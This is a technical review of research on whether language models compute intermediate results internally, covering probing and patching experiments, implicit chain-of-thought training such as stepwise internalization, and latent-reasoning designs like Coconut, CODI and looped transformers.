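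High probe scores are ambiguous too. Every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace in the model's state at the end of the prompt, including the colour of park benches in an irrelevant sentence. After "b = 4 + 1", later states will presumably contain traces of the 4 and the 1. A probe trained to predict b can use those traces to estimate the sum, even if the model has never added the two digits.

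### Three tests for a computed value

Shalev Merin proposed several tests to distinguish a computed value from copies of the numbers used to compute it. The problem that includes b = 4 + 1 can illustrate the main tests.

A linear probe given only the two digits, each encoded separately, can't add them exactly. But it can do better than chance, since a large first digit makes a large sum more likely. Its accuracy is the highest that copies of the digits alone can explain. If a probe on the model's hidden state is more accurate, the model has combined the digits in some way.

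The operation-swap test compares prompts that contain "b = 4 + 1" with prompts that contain "b = 4 − 1". If the state represents b, it should reflect 5 for the first set of prompts and 3 for the second. The comparison is needed because a state that mixes the codes for 4 and 1 without adding them may make 4 + 1 and 4 − 1 equally easy to read from it.

The original test compared the accuracy of probes, and it failed when Shalev Merin tried it on a case where the correct result was certain. One token before the model writes b, the state identifies the pair of digits so completely that a probe can read even random functions of them with at least 99% accuracy. The sum therefore did not stand out. The revised test measures how much of the variation between states each candidate value explains. It detected a in Qwen2.5-7B and b in Mistral-7B, the two models tested, one token before the model wrote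 the value. It gave no false positives on 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies and mixtures but no computed value.

The copy-controlled clamp tests whether the model uses the value of b. The researcher takes a prompt with b = 4 + 1, replaces only the part of the state that represents b with the corresponding part from a prompt with b = 4 + 2, and checks whether the model continues as if b were 6. That part overlaps with the code for the copied digit, so the replacement might also bring in the 2, and the model could then add 4 and 2 itself. To prevent this, the clamp leaves out every direction that represents the copied digit.

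Applied just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, this clamp made the model write the partner's value in 61% of pairs, while a random replacement of the same size never did. In a shortened chain of the form "b = 5, a = 7", a clamp that included the copied digit changed the written b in 30% of pairs, compared with 2% when the digit was excluded to control for copying. Without that control, a researcher would have concluded that the model works out b early and relies on it.

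### Readable in two places, used in one

The clamp also has to work for values that the model never writes. Shalev Merin tested this with two-hop recall, using the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The country is the bridge entity and appears nowhere in the text. The test covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model, again Qwen2.5-7B, could recall both facts for every city.

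| Test | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Country can be read from the state | 94–96% from layer 8 | 92–100% from layer 12 |
| Whole state replaced: answer becomes the other country's capital | 85% | 0% |
| Only the country's part replaced | 79% | 0% |

The country's representation at the end of the prompt has no effect on the answer, although a probe alone would suggest that this position and the city's token are about equally important. Replacing the hidden state at the city's token still changed the answer in 58% of prompts after layer 20, but never after layer 24. Between those layers, either the country or the finished capital must therefore be copied from the city's token to the last token, and until then the last token's own copy of the country makes no difference.

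In their earlier work on the layer order of hops, Biran and colleagues could also read bridge entities at both positions, though they used different models. The city experiment supports their account that the first hop happens at the subject. But the layer at which a bridge entity becomes readable at the last token may have little to do with when the model performs the second hop.

### Does a sub-answer travel to the answer?

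Shalev Merin used these tools to repeat the experiment by Kudo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, one of their nine models. The standard probe did somewhat better than theirs, reading b before the chain in 64% of problems and a in 32%. The states also contained combinations of the digits that copies alone could not explain. But the operation swap gave no clear result at any position before the chain.

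Other evidence suggests the chain does not rely on a value of b computed earlier. In a small check of 40 pairs, replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation, or at the end of the prompt, never changed the b the model wrote. The chain repeats the equation, so the model can calculate b from that text. In the shortened chain, which doesn't repeat the equation, replacing the whole state at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the code for the copied digit changed it just as often, so the model takes the digits from the prompt and does the sum when it writes b.

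Still, Shalev Merin concludes that the tests can't show whether the states also contain b before the chain begins. In the control experiments, the operation swap gave an equally unclear result three tokens before the model wrote b, so an unclear result doesn't show that b is absent.

Direct answers allowed a more decisive test. It uses pairs of problems that have the same answer but different sub-answers:

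- Original: a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1, so b = 5 and a = 7.
- Partner: a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 2, so b = 6 and a = 7.

Five tokens lie between the end of b's equation and the position that produces the answer: the semicolon, the "a" and question mark of the question, and the "a =" that introduces the answer. After every layer, Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five with those from the partner problem. If those tokens carried the value of b forward, the model would add the original problem's 2 to the partner's b, which is 6, and answer 8, which is wrong for both problems. For comparison, Shalev Merin made the same replacement at the digit that differs between the two equations for b.

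| Pairs | States replaced | First digit differs | Second digit differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Five tokens in between | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Same answer | The differing digit itself | 90% | 88% |
| Different answers | Five tokens in between | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Different answers | The differing digit itself | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The figures give the share of pairs in which the model produced the predicted answer. The upper rows show that the model does not work out b at its equation and pass it along by itself. But pairs with the same answer can't show whether the tokens carry a finished answer, because swapping one 7 for another changes nothing. The lower rows therefore use pairs that share the first number (the 2 in the example) but have different answers. In these pairs, the five tokens had a small effect, mostly from the equals sign directly before the answer. The model may therefore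 begin to form the answer slightly early, though copies of the digits could produce the same effect.

Replacing a digit's token after layer 22 of 28 still changed the answer in 40% to 70% of pairs, but replacing it after layer 23 did so in only 1% or 2%. By then, the position that produces the answer already contained the answer in most pairs. The model therefore collects the digits late and has the answer almost immediately, which leaves little room for two additions in sequence. Shalev Merin notes that a memorised table would produce the same pattern. Three single digits have few combinations to memorise, so the model may answer this "two-step" problem directly, without a separate sub-answer.

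The same model handled recall differently. It represented the country at the city's token from an early layer and used it there. Whether an unwritten sub-answer exists therefore depends on the task, and a result for one-digit sums may not hold for longer arithmetic. The experiment covers only problems the model answered correctly.

In one case, the operation swap did find an unwritten intermediate value. Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer that runs the same layers up to four times before it produces a token, solved word problems of the form a + b − c without writing the sum a + b. Just before the last digit of the answer, its states reflected a + b, or a − b when the story called for subtraction. The signal accounted for under 1% of the remaining variation. It is also ambiguous, because a + b always equals the answer plus c, and the model could have reached the answer by another route. Clamping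 the value changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random clamp, so it is still unclear whether Ouro uses the value.

### Moving a state from a chain into a direct answer

All these experiments test for one particular value. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested more broadly whether the hidden states behind a written chain contain more than its words do. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for the answer alone. They then copied the hidden state of a single token in the chain into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

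Llama solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. At least one pasted state led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. These included nearly all the problems that the chain got wrong. Of the roughly 200 problems that Llama's chain got wrong, there were only six where every pasted state failed.

Requiring only one successful attempt per problem is a generous standard, as it was for back-patching. An average chain has around 180 tokens, and the experiment covered every other layer, so there were roughly 3,000 attempts per problem. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those attempts still produced the right answer, so the content of the state usually matters. A fairer comparison for the 99.5% would be the share of problems solved by at least one of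 3,000 random vectors, which this test doesn't show.

The success rates of individual attempts say more about what the states contribute:

| Source of the pasted state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers used in calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6% | 36.0% |
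| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0% | 23.2% |

States from the results of calculations and the end of the chain were among the least helpful, though they should have worked best if the states helped because they contained sub-answers. After receiving a state from a verb or a noun, the models more often wrote out correct reasoning, despite the instruction to give only the answer. States from numbers and symbols tended to produce a short reply that was rarely right. Early states also needed room for a longer reply to be useful. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from restarting written reasoning, with the new text supplying the serial steps.

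The same explanation covers many of the chains that went wrong. A state from before the mistake contains nothing incorrect, so a second attempt from there may avoid the mistake. Consistent with this, successful states were much rarer in failed chains than in correct ones. Mehrafarin and colleagues describe the states as containing enough information to solve the task. This is true in the sense that the model can reach the answer from them, often by writing more, but the states need not already contain the answer.

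### Steering with a chain's own states

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) followed up in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* by using the successes and failures of such transplants to steer the direct answer. They covered GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each question, they labelled a chain state "recovering" if transplanting it gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

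A linear probe could distinguish the two types of state on new questions. Given one state of each type from the same task, Llama's probe ranked the recovering one higher about 84% of the time, and Qwen's about 80%. The probes also worked on tasks they weren't trained on, but less well.

For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas then averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones:

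d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Here c⁺ is the average of the recovering states and c⁻ the average of the failed states. They rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, without changing its length, and let the model write. They did this once per question, at a layer near the top of the model (29 of 32 in Llama). In one arithmetic problem, Llama's direct answer was −40 and its chain of thought ended in 80. After the rotation, it wrote four short lines and gave the right answer, 48.

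| Condition | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated towards the failed average | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Rotated towards the task's average direction | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

The comparison between the third row and chain of thought is uneven. The third row does better with a tenth of the text, but building its direction requires a complete chain, a transplant for each of the chain's states, and the correct answer, which is used to decide which states count as recovering. For a yes-or-no question, selecting the states that lead to "yes" could be enough to give the model the answer. The last row suggests the same problem, because a direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement,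 even on the questions it came from. The benefit is therefore specific to each question, not the result of a general switch into better reasoning.

In the short replies, the rotated models still wrote intermediate steps when the answer had to be calculated, but far fewer of them. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that a full chain is not the shortest route to the answer, which agrees with the evidence that models can drop much of their written text. But the result is weak evidence of how much a single pass can do. The states that make up each direction come from a chain of about 200 passes, so some of the serial work may have been finished before the rotation. Ruling this out would require a model that finds the direction from the question alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest training one but leave it to future work.

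## Training a model to do written steps in its layers

The rotations that improved direct answers required a written chain for every question. Another approach, called implicit chain of thought, uses written steps only during training, so the finished model needs just the question. The original motive was speed, since GPT-2 solved five-digit multiplication problems about seven times as fast without a chain as with one.

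### Predicting a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, used three models with the same number of layers, L:

1. A teacher learns to write the steps and then the answer. When it processes a chain of T tokens, it produces a grid of hidden states, L layers high and T tokens wide.
2. A student learns to answer from the question and L states from this grid, one per layer. They replace the student's own hidden states at the position right after the question.
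3. An emulator learns to predict those L states from the question alone, one at each of its layers.
4. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on questions and answers, without written steps.

The L states lie along a diagonal of the grid, from the first layer at the start of the chain to the last layer at its end. The state for layer l comes from chain token

t = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

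where Δ is the number of tokens to move right per layer. A five-digit multiplication has a chain of about 75 tokens, so 12 layers cover it evenly with a Δ of 6.7, using tokens 1, 7, 14 and so on up to 75. In its basic form, the emulator's training minimises the sum over all layers of ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖², the squared distance between the teacher's state and the predicted one.

The teacher's state at token 75 can draw on more than 70 earlier passes of 12 layers each. The emulator has to match that state after 12 layers, with some help from a small recurrent network. This can work only if most of the teacher's computation did not have to be sequential.

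Taking the teacher's states along the diagonal gave a validation accuracy of 100% on four-digit multiplication. Accuracy was only 30%, about the same as for direct answers, when all the states came from the first chain token, because the teacher had not yet written any steps.

Word problems posed another difficulty because a solution may begin with 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimises squared distance will predict the average of the two solutions' states, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore let the emulator choose among several candidates at each layer, using the teacher's written token to label the right one. This raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on GSM8K from 11% to 20%.

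These choices can be read as words. Before the last training stage, they resembled the teacher's steps, and GPT-2 Medium scored 9%. The last stage raised its score to 22% but made the words unintelligible. When only the student was trained in that stage, the score was 13%, so the system did better when its choices did not have to match the teacher's steps.

### Deleting the chain a few tokens at a time

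Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced a much simpler method called stepwise internalization. A single model learns to write the full chain, then keeps training while tokens disappear from the start of the chain. For a question x, chain tokens z₁ to z_m and an answer y, the loss after s deletions is

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, and then the answer, 408. It writes each number with its digits reversed, so the partial products are "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". After the first of the six partial-product tokens is deleted, the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3". After all six are deleted, it has to go straight to the answer.

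The schedule removes eight tokens per epoch (one round through the training data), so the 246-token chain for nine-digit numbers takes about 31 epochs to disappear. Each deletion changes the task abruptly. The researchers soften the change by resetting the optimizer, which otherwise carries over statistics from earlier gradients, and by removing a few extra tokens ahead of schedule about 2% of the time. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy dropped and did not recover when they left out either measure, removed 16 tokens per epoch, or deleted tokens from the end of the chain.

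These are the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Speed is relative to direct answers.

| Method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits | Speed, 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on direct answers | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Distillation (2023) | 97% | 10% | – | – | 0.71 |
| Stepwise internalization (2024) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Written chain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

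GPT-4, prompted with five examples, scored 4% on four-digit problems when it answered directly. When it wrote out a chain of thought first, it scored 77% on four-digit problems and 0% on nine-digit ones.

The 2023 results suggested that the number of layers was the obstacle. On five-digit problems, distillation gave 96% accuracy in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium but only 10% in the 12-layer model. Six months later, the 12-layer model reached 95% with stepwise internalization, so it did have enough layers. Deng and colleagues point out that distillation puts the whole chain into one column of states after the question, whereas deletion lets the model spread the work over all the input positions. They suspect this is also why deleting from the start of the chain works better. The model can do early steps while it reads the question, but later steps depend on earlier ones and would have to fit into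 the few positions between the chain and the answer.

GPT-2 Small could not fully internalize the chain for eleven-digit numbers. When it still wrote out part of the chain, it scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as with the full chain. A lack of layers is again an unlikely cause, because an earlier project cited by Deng and colleagues used an arithmetic-specific method to train GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps. Unstable training is a more plausible cause, since of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one solved the task and the other failed.

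### A multiplication circuit with two layers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues used stepwise internalization to teach four-digit multiplication to a model with two layers and four attention heads. It got 100% of test problems right. Models trained only on answers got about 1% right, whether they had the same architecture or 12 layers.

Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The hundreds digit of the product depends on three products of single digits: 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The tens column adds up to 16, so it passes on a carry of 1. The running sum for the hundreds column is therefore 19, which gives the digit 9 and a carry of 1 for the next column. In general, the running sum for column k is

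ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1},

where s_k is the sum of the digit products in that column and r_{k−1} is the carry from the column before. The model finds the hundreds digit in two stages:

1. In layer 1, heads at different positions each attend to one digit from each number. The heads at the last digit of 5015 pick up the pair for 3 × 5. At its hundreds digit, one head picks up the pair for 3 × 1 and another the pair for 1 × 0. At the first digit of the answer, two heads pick up the pairs for the tens column.
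2. In layer 2, the position that is about to write the hundreds digit attends to these three positions and collects what they have stored.

A written chain for such a problem has 46 tokens, but the digit products don't depend on one another, so the model can compute all of them in one layer by using many positions at once. Later tokens can then use these products, as they can any other hidden states.

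The output of a layer-1 head is close to a weighted sum of the codes for two digits, so attention stores a pair of digits that the MLP then has to multiply, although Bai and colleagues describe the stored values as partial products. They reconstructed the storage pattern from attention averaged over 1,000 problems, which shows where information flows more clearly than what the model computes with it. A layer-2 probe read the running sum far more accurately in the successful model than in the one trained only on answers. The successful model's final states also arrange the ten digits as the corners of a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, while the unsuccessful model shows no such order.

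A direct answer in this experiment also takes more than one pass. The product has eight digits, written from lowest to highest, and the model makes a full pass for each. For a product of two nine-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small makes up to 18 passes through its 12 layers. The digits already written may help with the carries, the part of multiplication that looks most sequential. But models trained only on answers get the same number of passes, so the extra passes can't explain why those models fail.

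### Why ordinary training gets stuck

When Bai and colleagues tracked the error for each digit during ordinary training, the two lowest digits and the highest one improved first, followed by the hundreds digit. The four digits in between never improved. The thousands digit depends on ten products of digit pairs, counting those that affect it only through carries. By the end of training, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but almost never got a whole answer right.

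They then trained the two-layer model without a chain but with an extra task, in which two of its layer-2 heads had to predict the running sum for each column. Accuracy rose to 99%. The extra task adds no layers or passes, so two layers were always enough for the computation, but ordinary training had not taught the model to do it. The chain helped in the same way, by supplying labels for intermediate results.

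*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It argues that the distant connections between digits come from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a rule that uses only neighbouring cells is enough, and a model with 321 parameters can learn it. But that model applies its rule repeatedly, so its success doesn't show how much computation fits into a fixed number of layers.

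### Intermediate values in two models

Multiplication suits this kind of training because so much of it can happen in parallel. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used problems in which each value depends on the one before:

E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1; A?

The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu trained a probe at each layer to read each value from the last token of the prompt. Because all values lay between 0 and 19, guessing would score 5%. Yu tested Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to answer immediately, and a version of Mistral 7B trained on GSM8K with stepwise internalization.

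In Qwen, the probes found the first value and the answer but hardly any of the values in between. In Mistral, by contrast, the values appeared one after another in successively deeper layers. The second value began to appear around layer 20 in three-step problems and layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values had not appeared by the last of the model's 32 layers.

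Yet Qwen gave far more correct answers. Yu also tested the same problems with the equations in reverse order and with all numbers divided by 10:

| Version | Qwen, 3 steps | Qwen, 4 steps | Qwen, 5 steps | Mistral, 3 steps | Mistral, 4 steps | Mistral, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Reversed | 89.0% | 41.9% | 14.9% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |
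| Divided by 10 | 90.1% | 80.5% | 59.1% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 5.4% |

Yu suspects that Qwen relies on experience to guess the answer, but there are at least two other explanations. Qwen could work out D at the second equation, C at the third and so on while reading, so the last token would never need to contain them. Reversing the equations prevents this, because each one then depends on a value that comes later, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems by 50 points. Qwen could also add 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 in parallel, without working out the intermediate values. A probe at the last token would miss both methods. Each probe also had only 1,600 training examples, and Shalev Merin's experiments showed that a standard probe can easily miss information that is present.

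The Mistral result is the clearest sign in this research of a trained model running out of layers, but it calls for some caution because the model had learned from word problems, not lists of equations. Dividing the numbers by 10 cut accuracy on three-step problems from 78% to 10% without adding any steps, so the unfamiliar format probably accounts for some of the failures. Yu also did not test whether changing an intermediate value inside the model would change its answer.

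### Deleting steps from the puzzle

In the puzzle, A holds and the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E lead to E. Suppose the six-layer model follows one arrow per layer and has learned to write B, C, D, E and then "yes". Each deletion moves one more step into the first pass:

| Text still written | First token found in |
|---|---|
| B, C, D, E, yes | layer 2 |
| C, D, E, yes | layer 3 |
| D, E, yes | layer 4 |
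| E, yes | layer 5 |
| yes | layer 6 |

Each deletion uses up a spare layer. If the prompt added E→F and asked about F, the last deletion would require a seventh layer. The model could still keep one letter of its chain, writing "C" after three layers and, in the next pass, finding D, E and F in layers 2 to 4 and "yes" in layer 5. The partly shortened chains for eleven-digit multiplication are a similar compromise. Alternatively, the model could learn to merge rules in parallel and answer without writing anything.

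In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training leads a model to do one step per layer or to use a parallel shortcut. Their main task was counting modulo n, where each input is added to the current state and the sum wraps round after n − 1. On sequences of 15 to 25 inputs, four-layer transformers could learn the task with a written chain but not from final answers alone. Deleting the chain one step at a time often left a model that answered new sequences perfectly, sometimes even with a single layer.

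A one-layer model can't perform 25 updates one after another in a single pass, so it must have learned a shortcut. For a given number of parameters, wider models also did better than deeper ones, and models with 25 layers, one for each update, did poorly. The steps of the chain therefore did not simply move into successive layers.

Counting modulo n was harder to internalize when n was prime. Counting modulo 12 splits into counting modulo 3 and modulo 4, which a model can do in parallel with a smaller MLP, but counting modulo 11 can't be split this way. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that this explains the difference.

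The shortcuts worked less well on sequences whose inputs had unusually high or low totals. Accuracy on these sequences fell as the chain got shorter, but it barely dropped in models that wrote every step. The shortcuts that Liu, Ash and colleagues found for the light switch were fragile in the same way.

These experiments don't test the limit on serial depth, because they cover only counting and shuffles of three objects, which a fixed number of layers can handle at any length. For long lists of five-cup shuffles, the limit on one-pass accuracy would apply no matter how gradually training removed the written steps.

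### Why gradual deletion makes learning easier

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that deletion works for the hard version of parity, in which only an unknown subset of the bits counts. The chain gives the running parity of the relevant bits. Their simplified one-layer model adds up the bits it attends to, and a fixed MLP outputs whether the sum is odd.

Suppose the relevant bits are the 2nd, 5th and 9th. After training with the full chain, the position that writes the first step attends to bit 2. When that step is deleted, the same position must produce the parity of bits 2 and 5. It already attends to bit 2, so the model only has to learn to attend to bit 5 as well. After the next deletion, the position must produce the parity of all three bits, which adds only bit 9. Training on answers alone fails because the model has to search through all the possible subsets at once, and deleting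 one step at a time avoids that search.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task with an MLP that can combine only two bits. For eight relevant bits, the chain gives the parity of each of four pairs, then of each of two groups of four, then of all eight. The training method removes one of these levels at a time and fills the gaps with zeros, so the model can still compute at those positions. The model needs three layers for eight bits, and log₂ k layers for k bits. Tsilivis and colleagues needed only one layer because their MLP can read the parity from a sum of any size. So the number of layers an internalized chain needs depends both on how much a single layer can do and on how the steps depend on one another.

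### How much of the gain survives

Stepwise internalization works less well on school mathematics than on multiplication. The table shows how much of the improvement from a written chain remains on GSM8K after this training. The last row comes from *CODI* (2025), which tried stepwise internalization on a newer model to compare it with its own method.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain internalized | Chain written | Share of the gain kept |
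|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31% | 19% | 62% | none |

Mistral's 51% after internalization was notable in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 44% with direct answers, though GPT-4 reached 91% with a written chain of thought. The two GPT-2 models kept the largest share of the gain from written steps, but their gain was also the smallest. Llama did worse after internalization than after ordinary training on direct answers.

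The length of the chain can't explain these losses. The GSM8K chains contained only equations and had a median length of about 20 tokens, less than a tenth as long as the chains GPT-2 Small internalized for nine-digit multiplication. Multiplication follows the same procedure every time, whereas a word problem also requires the model to work out which calculations to do. When the chains also included explanations in ordinary language, GPT-2's accuracy after internalization fell to 3%, compared with 19% for direct answers. *CODI* attributes this to the greater length of the text, which makes gradual deletion harder. None of these results shows whether the model had too few layers or the training failed.

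Some later methods keep more of the gain by putting something in place of the chain. Li, Li and colleagues trained placeholders to resemble the hidden states of written steps. On logic puzzles, these came close to a full chain and ran 54 times as fast. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier methods that reason in hidden states fall further behind written chains in models above a billion parameters. Their own model, which repeats its layers, comes within a point of written chains at three billion.

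*Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) reports that training on written reasoning raised scores on questions about long documents by 3.3 points for Qwen and 9.9 points for Mistral. Its method adjusts how strongly the weights learned from that training are merged into the model. A weaker merge avoided most of the written reasoning, while the explicit version produced 12.4 times as many tokens. Questions about documents may need few dependent steps, so these gains do not show that the models perform long chains of reasoning internally.

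A more direct way to test depth is to lengthen the problems during training instead of shortening the chain. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to choose the next move in a search, gradually increasing how many steps ahead it had to look. The model reached 98% accuracy on problems that required a lookahead of up to 256 steps, compared with 45% after the same amount of training without the gradual increase. It has only 28 layers, so it can't have followed one step per layer. Repeatedly merging steps in pairs would cover 256 steps in eight rounds.

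Progress slowed as training continued, and a curve fitted to it levels off at a maximum lookahead that is higher for larger models. That maximum is extrapolated from training runs, and it could reflect the number of layers or the limits of this training method.

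## Feeding hidden states back instead of words

Internalizing a chain of thought removes the written steps but adds no layers, so the work still has to fit into the model's ordinary passes. Other designs drop the words but keep the extra passes by feeding a hidden state back into the first layer, where a written word would otherwise enter. A word carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each.

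In the puzzle with A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, the six-layer model could not finish in one pass when the prompt added E→F and asked about F. It could find F in layer 6 but had no layer left to compare F with the question. If the model feeds its last hidden state back in, a second pass can make the comparison without the model writing out F.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, call their version Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model uses its last hidden state directly as the next input embedding, instead of using it to choose a word. Each state fed back this way is called a continuous thought. A marker after the question puts the model in this mode, and after a fixed number of thoughts a second marker switches it back to writing words.

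Training starts with complete written chains and replaces them in stages, as in stepwise internalization. At stage k, continuous thoughts take the place of the first k steps. For the puzzle's chain "B, C, D, E, yes", the model at stage 2 would produce two thoughts and then write "D, E, yes". The loss covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts only have to help predict that text and don't have to encode B and C. The training signal can flow back through the thoughts into earlier passes, which sampling a word would prevent. This method is slow because n thoughts require n + 1 passes in sequence, even during training.

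Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K and two sets of logic problems, with six thoughts per problem. The written chains averaged 25 tokens on GSM8K and 49 on ProsQA, where the model has to find a path through a graph of invented categories.

| Training | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
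| Same stages, filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Thoughts from the start, no stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut beat written chain of thought on ProsQA by almost 20 points, but so did models that had the same staged training and fed no hidden states back. The gain therefore comes from the training, and GPT-2 can evidently solve these problems within its 12 layers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks. On GSM8K, feeding hidden states back added 10 points over filler tokens. But stepwise internalization had reached 30% without any intermediate thoughts by deleting the chain more gradually, so Coconut's lead over the best method without feedback is only about 4 points.

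Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result as a search. They made the model switch to words early and looked at the probabilities of its next step. In one problem, the model gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33, after one thought, but after two thoughts it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on another branch. They conclude that a thought can hold several branches at once and that the model explores them level by level, as in breadth-first search. But an ordinary model also assigns probabilities to several next words before it picks one, so a spread of probabilities is weak evidence of a search. Filler also worked equally well, so the high accuracy doesn't depend on passing several branches from one thought to the next.

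### CODI

*CODI* feeds states back in the same way, after a small network has adjusted them, but trains everything in one stage. A single model learns two tasks. As teacher, it writes the chain and the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The link between the tasks is one token just before the answer, the colon in "The answer is:". The training loss is

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_match,

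where L_match is the average distance, over all layers, between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at that colon. Training moves only the student's states to reduce this distance. The teacher's colon can attend to a complete written chain, and the student has to reach a similar state with six thoughts.

The training chains leave out their last step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from the text, and its state at the colon would reflect the copying more than the reasoning. Including that step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the matching term instead lowered it to 24.5%.

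With the full method, GPT-2 came close to the 44.1% it reached with a written chain, compared with 19.1% for direct answers. Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% with a written chain and 30.9% for direct answers. The two models kept 98% and 80% of the gain from a written chain, far more than they kept after stepwise internalization. CODI was 2.7 times as fast as a written chain. But these chains were short, and accuracy fell when the model used more than six thoughts. *CODI* suggests that most of the problems needed no more steps and that longer sequences are harder to train.

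Some thoughts can be read as numbers by applying the model's output step to them. For problems that GPT-2 answered correctly, the intermediate results read this way matched the reference solution in 97% of cases when the problem had one intermediate result and 75% when it had three. A number counted as a match if it was among the five most likely words, and the test did not check whether the model used it.

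### Looped models

A looped model repeats some or all of its layers before it produces a token. Each repetition updates the states at the existing positions instead of passing one vector to a new position, so the sequence doesn't get longer. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that the model can therefore use more repetitions at test time without additional parameters or input.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model, Huginn, without any special reasoning data. They describe it as a proof of concept whose performance on reasoning tasks improved greatly with more loops. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and can run up to 50 loops, at which point it uses as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. More loops also take more time and, with a standard cache, more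 memory, because the cache stores a separate set of states for each loop.

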